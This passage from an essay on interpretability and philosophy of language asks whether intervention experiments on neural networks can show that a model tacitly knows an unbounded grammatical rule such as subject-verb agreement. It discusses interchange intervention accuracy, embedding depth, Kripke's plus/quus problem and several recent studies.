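Evans asked for a single state, but most of these experiments found sharing that varied in strength. Boguraev and colleagues ask how causally systematic a model's behaviour must be to count as following a rule. They add that the categories may be fuzzy in people too, in which case people may not meet Evans's criterion for a general filler-gap rule either. That would be a reason to reconsider the rule or the criterion, but the models would still have several overlapping states rather than one.

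A transfer score of 62% could have different causes. One state might serve every construction, but the learned direction might capture it imperfectly because the direction also includes features of the training sentences. The failure of DAS on new vocabulary makes this plausible. Alternatively, each construction might combine a shared state with one of its own. An experimenter could distinguish these by disabling the shared part and testing the model on each construction. If the model fails on all of them, the shared part is necessary for each. If it still handles them with reduced accuracy, it probably also uses something else for each one.

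Asymmetric transfer can also be consistent with a common cause. Suppose questions and topicalization share a state for gaps, but questions also rely on a separate state. A direction learned from topicalization would capture the shared state and work fairly well on questions, while one learned from questions might mix the two states and work less well on topicalization. Similarly, Desai and Nair propose that frequent questions develop a more specific representation.

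This arrangement would fit a grammar with a general axiom for gaps and an additional axiom for questions, since Evans allowed several states to contribute to one performance, as with *a* and *F* in *Fa*. It would not fit a grammar that explains every question by the general axiom alone. Researchers should specify the additional axiom before testing it, because otherwise they could explain any degree of transfer by adding more axioms.

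### Would a shared state be knowledge of English?

Suppose an experimenter finds one state that handles the subject's number in both English and Bulgarian. This state might seem to be knowledge of the English agreement rule, since it helps to explain every English sentence the rule covers. Evans's common-cause condition allows the state to explain other things too.

But the state may represent only that the subject is plural, which is not a rule of either language. The model needs something further to produce "are" in English or the right verb form in Bulgarian. A plurality state used for every language cannot by itself be knowledge of how English marks its verbs, just as the unit for John in Network C was not knowledge of what any one name denotes. Even a model that handled only Chinese, whose verbs do not agree with their subjects, might represent whether a subject is plural.

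Gidi and colleagues found something closer to a shared rule, because the attention heads they identified carried information that determined the verb's form and mattered most where a language marks agreement. If the weights of these heads explain agreement in many languages, they might correspond to a general axiom, such as that a verb agrees with its subject. The model would also need states that specify which languages have agreement and which forms they use. Its knowledge of the English rule would then consist of the general state and the states specific to English.

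Changing the weights would help test this. Suppose we alter the shared heads so that plural subjects take singular verbs. If the general axiom is right, agreement should reverse in both English and Bulgarian. If we then restore the heads and change only the states that select English verb forms, agreement should change only in English. If every change to English also altered Bulgarian, the model would have a rule for the two languages together but no separate knowledge of the rule for English.

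## Can tests on finitely many sentences show knowledge of an unbounded rule?

Evans's toy language has only a hundred sentences, so an experimenter could test them all. In English, the rule that a verb agrees with its subject covers infinitely many sentences, because we can always put another clause between the two. A network that passes every swap we try might follow the rule without limit, or only up to a point that our sentences never reach.

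### A score belongs to a distribution

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines scores such as interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) as the expected result when inputs come from one stated distribution and interventions from another. Changing either distribution changes what the score measures, so different scores for the same pair of networks can be equally correct. In one experiment, Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a compressed version in which one layer was cut from 512 units to 256. Each intervention replaced some of the retained coordinates with their values from another image. The two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each coordinate had a 10% chance of being replaced, and 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

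More testing does not remove this dependence. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, about 18,400 independent tests are enough to estimate IIA to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, but only for the chosen distribution.

This problem is worse for an infinite language, because the probabilities of all depths of embedding must add up to 1, so no distribution can give every depth the same weight. For any small number ε, there is a depth beyond which all sentences together have a probability below ε. A network that fails on all of those sentences loses less than ε from its score, so it can score almost perfectly while failing at all but finitely many depths.

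### Agreement through two levels of embedding

For example, consider sentences with clauses nested inside one another:

- No embedding: "The dog barks."
- One level: "The dog that the cats chase barks."
- Two levels: "The dog that the cats that the boy likes chase barks."

The main verb, "barks", must agree with the first noun at every depth. Suppose a network has three memory slots and keeps each subject's number in one of them until it reaches that subject's verb. Two levels of embedding fill all three slots. A third level adds a fourth subject, whose number replaces the oldest entry, the number of the first noun. The network then has no stored number when it reaches the main verb, and uses a singular verb.

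We can test this three-slot network by replacing the first noun's number with the source's, immediately after the network reads that noun. The unbounded rule predicts that the main verb will always have the source's number. This is correct for bases with up to two levels. For deeper bases, the network always produces a singular verb, which is correct only when the source's subject is singular. If half the sources are singular, then

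IIA = 1 − ½ × (share of bases with more than two levels).

A bounded rule fits the network better. Under this rule, the main verb agrees with the first noun if the sentence has at most two levels of embedding, and is singular otherwise. The table compares the two rules under four distributions. In the second distribution, 90% of sentences have no embedding, 9% have one level, 0.9% have two and 0.1% have more.

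| Depths of the base sentences | IIA, unbounded rule | IIA, bounded rule |
|---|---|---|
| None, one and two levels, equally often | 100% | 100% |
| Mostly shallow, 0.1% deeper than two | 99.95% | 100% |
| None to nine levels, equally often | 65% | 100% |
| Only three levels or more | 50% | 100% |

The first distribution cannot distinguish the rules. The second could in principle, but a test with 1,000 pairs has about a 61% chance of finding no error. Only the last two clearly reveal the failure.

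Some theorists work with bounded rules from the start. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) analyses what transformers can represent for grammars of limited depth, and excludes recursive grammars. It defends the limit by arguing that human working memory makes deep nesting rare in natural language.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised the same problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and equals 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both. Kripke asked what fact about you makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer to 68 + 57, given what you meant by "plus". The bounded agreement rule is like quus, with its cutoff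 at two levels of embedding.

One reply is that you meant plus because you are disposed to give the sum. Kripke objected that our dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too large for anyone to grasp, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. He added that your dispositions determine what you will answer, but not what you should answer given what you meant.

A defender of dispositions can say that you are disposed to give the sum but that limited memory or noise sometimes interferes. Similarly, salt remains soluble even in saturated water. Kripke answered that we have no idea what people would do with vastly enlarged brains. If we define ideal conditions as those in which they would give the sum, we assume what we set out to prove. Jerry Fodor replied that physicists rely on the ideal gas law without knowing what would happen if its idealised conditions held.

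With a network, we can enlarge the memory and test whether it handles deeper sentences. But Kripke's charge of circularity still applies to the design of the experiment. If we train the new memory until the network gets deeper sentences right, we may simply have taught it the unbounded rule. The enlargement must therefore reuse mechanisms that the network already has.

Evans also set a weaker requirement than Kripke. He required a state that explains what a speaker understands, but it need not justify the speaker's answers.

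### Where does the limit lie?

A finite network can have a standing state for an unbounded rule if its limits lie elsewhere. To see how an experimenter could tell, compare the three-slot network with a depth-specific network. The depth-specific network has separate mechanisms for sentences with no embedding, one level and two levels. Each mechanism has its own store for the first noun's number and its own link to the main verb, and the link works only at that depth. In deeper sentences, no mechanism operates and the network uses a singular verb. The two networks choose the same main verb in every sentence, but they respond differently to three changes:

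| Change | Three-slot network | Depth-specific network |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the main verb of a three-level sentence, insert the stored plural from a one-level sentence | Plural verb | Singular verb |
| Add a fourth slot that uses the existing slots' weights | Correct with three levels as well | No effect |
| Reverse one link from a stored number to the main verb | Reverses agreement at all three depths | Reverses agreement at one depth |

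In the three-slot network, the link from stored number to verb works at any depth as long as a number is available, so the limit comes from the memory. The depth-specific network has no mechanism that extends to a fourth case, so the bounded rule describes it better.

The experimenter must insert only the subject's number. If they copy everything the network holds just before the verb, the depth-specific network also receives the signal that the sentence has one level, and it produces a plural verb. Inserting a direction that merely makes plural verbs more likely is also not enough.

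A sceptic could object that having exactly three slots is a standing state corresponding to the cutoff in the bounded rule. The best answer is to check what else the network uses the slots for. If it also uses them to match brackets or remember names, the same limit will appear in those tasks, and a cutoff in the agreement rule would duplicate a general fact about memory. If it uses them only for agreement, the difference between a bounded rule and an unbounded rule with limited memory is much less clear.

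Inserting a state in the opposite direction helps to locate a failure. Suppose we take the number the network holds just before the main verb of a deep sentence and insert it into a simple sentence. If the simple sentence's verb then agrees with the deep sentence's subject, the network kept the number through the embedding but failed to use it. In the three-slot network, this insertion fails because the number is already gone by then. The insertion succeeds if we take the number immediately after the first noun, so the network lost it between those two points.

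### Crossing a clause boundary

Boguraev and colleagues tested whether a mechanism for filler-gap dependencies extends to one more clause. They learned directions from sentences with a single clause between the filler and the gap, as in "I know who the man liked". They tested these directions on longer versions of the same construction, such as "I know who the boy said that the man liked". If they learned a direction at "the", for example, they tested it at "the" in both clauses. For comparison, they also learned directions from the longer sentences.

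They reasoned that if syntax is modular, the directions should work in both clauses. The results were mixed. Transfer was above chance at the filler, the first "the" and the first noun. It fell at the first verb, remained weak up to the second "the", then recovered and was clearly above chance at the final verb.

The early success is weak evidence for an unbounded rule, because the model has not yet processed anything that distinguishes the longer sentence from the shorter one. The fall at the first verb is only weak evidence against such a rule, because a single general rule could require different states at "liked" and "said". In the short sentence, the gap comes straight after "liked", but in the longer one, the model must carry "who" past "said".

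The weak transfer at the second "the" is harder to explain away, because in both kinds of sentence the model is about to read a subject and still has to find a gap for "who". The model may represent the filler differently inside another clause, or the learned direction may include features of the start of a sentence. Success at the final verb does not decide between these explanations, since the direction there could partly reflect the next word.

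Boguraev and colleagues write in their introduction that generalisation "does not seem to extend across clausal boundaries". Their detailed results are less negative, but they involve only one extra clause, so even complete generalisation would have been consistent with many bounded rules.

### Using internal states to predict new behaviour

If a network follows a general rule, its internal variables should help us predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs, as Geiger and colleagues require of a good explanation. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works in four steps:

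1. Use familiar inputs to find a subspace for a variable in the proposed algorithm, for example with distributed alignment search.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar input and record the variable's value.
3. Insert this value into several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. The more consistently the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the more confident we can be that the model's answer to the unfamiliar input is right.

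The measure of success was the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one task, the model had to predict which of two names comes next, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when the language of the prompts changed. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 at identifying the correct answers, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. When a question about whether a price lies in a given range used a new currency format, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856 and confidence scored 0.631. The advantage was smaller on multiple-choice questions with distracting text, at 0.810 and 0.770. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such tests.

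This is good evidence that causal variables can remain informative when inputs change, but none of the tasks tests a rule of grammar. Most of the changes also kept the structure of the problem the same, whereas deeper embedding makes the structure larger.

Huang and colleagues also found that subspaces with higher IIA generally gave better predictions on familiar inputs, until IIA came close to 100%. However, some states in early layers had high IIA but poorly predicted whether the model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not its final answer is right. The first noun's number in the three-slot network is such a state. The network always stores it correctly at first, so we cannot use this early state to predict whether the network will still have the number at the main verb.

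### Nested brackets and nested clauses

In the most direct intervention study of nesting, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on bracket sequences such as "( [ { } ] )", with at least 20 types of bracket and up to 10 or 18 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the network must find the most recent one that is still open.

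At each closing bracket, attention in the second layer went almost entirely to the matching opening bracket. Blocking this link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points in the harder versions of the task, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. A probe could also decode nesting depth from the network's activations, but removing the direction it used had almost no effect.

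One attention mechanism therefore seems to serve every depth in the data, as we would expect of a common cause. Removing depth had only a small effect, which is also some evidence against a rule with an explicit cutoff, since such a rule would have to use the depth. But this evidence is not conclusive, because attention to the correct bracket fell greatly when the directions that probes had found were removed from the attention calculation itself.

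The study does not show that the mechanism works without limit. To test unfamiliar depths, it seems to have trained the probes on shallow sequences and tested them on deep ones, when the network had already learned from both. A transformer has no memory slots to run out of, because its attention can look back at any earlier word in its input. Its limit may instead be how sharply attention can pick out one bracket among many, and relieving that would require a different intervention from adding memory.

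Sharma and colleagues found a similar mechanism in small networks trained on artificial English sentences with up to three phrases between subject and verb. Blocking the link from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. In the fourth, the link had to be blocked in both layers. These phrases add distance and misleading nouns, but they don't add subjects whose verbs come later. No one appears to have run comparable interventions on deeply embedded English clauses.

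Other studies, which measured only behaviour, suggest where the limits may lie. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained small transformers on nested parentheses. Their error stayed low when the text grew longer at the same depth, but rose as the nesting deepened. The paper conjectures that weights capable of handling very deep nesting exist, but that training fails to find them. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a model that failed on purely nested arithmetic expressions with two or more levels, which were rare in its training data. When expressions with two to four levels made up about 30% of the data, the same architecture succeeded up to ten levels, so the original failure was due to training, not the architecture. But the two versions had different weights, so the second model's success does not show that the first already had the rule.

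People have trouble with nesting too. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) attributes the difficulty of sentences with two nested clauses to strain on working memory. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons in which people stayed above chance on more deeply nested sentences, while LSTMs' accuracy collapsed and even strong transformers failed at long-range dependencies.

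Later results look different. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a large language model saw two or eight example sentences before each test and outperformed people on almost all the nested agreement structures. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, and two sentences are unlikely to teach a model English agreement. This suggests that the model already had the relevant standing states and that the examples helped it apply them. An experimenter would still have to look inside the model to find out whether it uses the same state at every depth of nesting.

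### Choosing the inputs

Templates let an experimenter control the depth of embedding and test each depth equally often. The results support conclusions about the structures in the templates, but a mechanism found with one template may not operate outside it. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) checked this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b. They used sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are" to find a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, then tested it on other sentences.

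The necessity score is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when the circuit's activations are replaced by their averages. The sufficiency score compares the effect of swapping the circuit's activations with the effect of changing the whole sentence.

| Material between subject and verb | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, as in the original template | 78% | 83% |
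| Relative clause with a gap for its subject | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with a gap for its object | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Varied, in 80 natural examples | 73% | 82% |

The circuit handles more than one template, although it failed when Yao and colleagues added an adverb. The tests did not include deep embedding, so they support a rule that covers several structures but not one that covers every depth of embedding.

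Natural text is the best guide to what a network ordinarily does, which is what Evans wanted a tacit state to explain. But deep embedding is so rare in natural text that a network with a low limit on embedding depth could score almost perfectly. Natural sentences also seldom come in matched pairs, so Yao and colleagues had to write the second sentence of each pair by hand.

An experimenter can also search for failures. One reliable failure refutes the claim that a network's behaviour follows a rule everywhere, but a search that finds none is only as persuasive as it was thorough. Asiaee's method lets an experimenter concentrate on suspected failures, then reweights the results so that the average still describes the original distribution. If that distribution contains mostly shallow sentences, the method would quickly reveal the three-slot network's failures on deep ones, but the reweighted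 IIA would still be about 99.95%. The experimenter should therefore also report the score at each depth.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found failures without deciding in advance where to look, by grouping inputs whose states could be swapped with one another successfully. In one task, a small Gemma model read a list of ten short statements and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model found the answer by the statement's position in the list. Swaps in both directions worked for only 24% of pairs, and the successful inputs mostly concerned the first three statements or the last. Testing only those positions would have made the hypothesis look nearly correct.

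Dividing inputs in this way can also protect a bad hypothesis. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) assigns different inputs to different algorithms, each of which must reach a minimum IIA on its own share. For the three-slot network, we could assign sentences with up to two levels to the unbounded rule and the rest to "always singular", but this combination is equivalent to the bounded rule. To defend the unbounded rule, we need evidence that the division reflects a limit on memory rather than a difference between two rules.

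Evidence for an unbounded rule may require states that no input produces. Lorenz and Tull define interchange abstraction, which is weaker than constructive abstraction because it requires agreement only on states that arise from the network's own inputs. If we restrict the inputs to two levels of embedding, both the bounded and unbounded rules meet this requirement for the three-slot network. Inserting a stored plural into a deeper sentence goes beyond this requirement, because no input produces that combination, even though the plural comes from a real input. Adding a fourth slot changes the network, so it is not an interchange intervention.

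A memory limit prevents these abnormal states from occurring, so banning them from tests would hide what we want to find, as with the network that interprets "not" by three routes. Tests that create these states support a claim about what a network's mechanisms could do, not what the network does now. To guard against hidden routes, the experimenter should disable the weights that read the inserted number and check that agreement also fails in shallow sentences.
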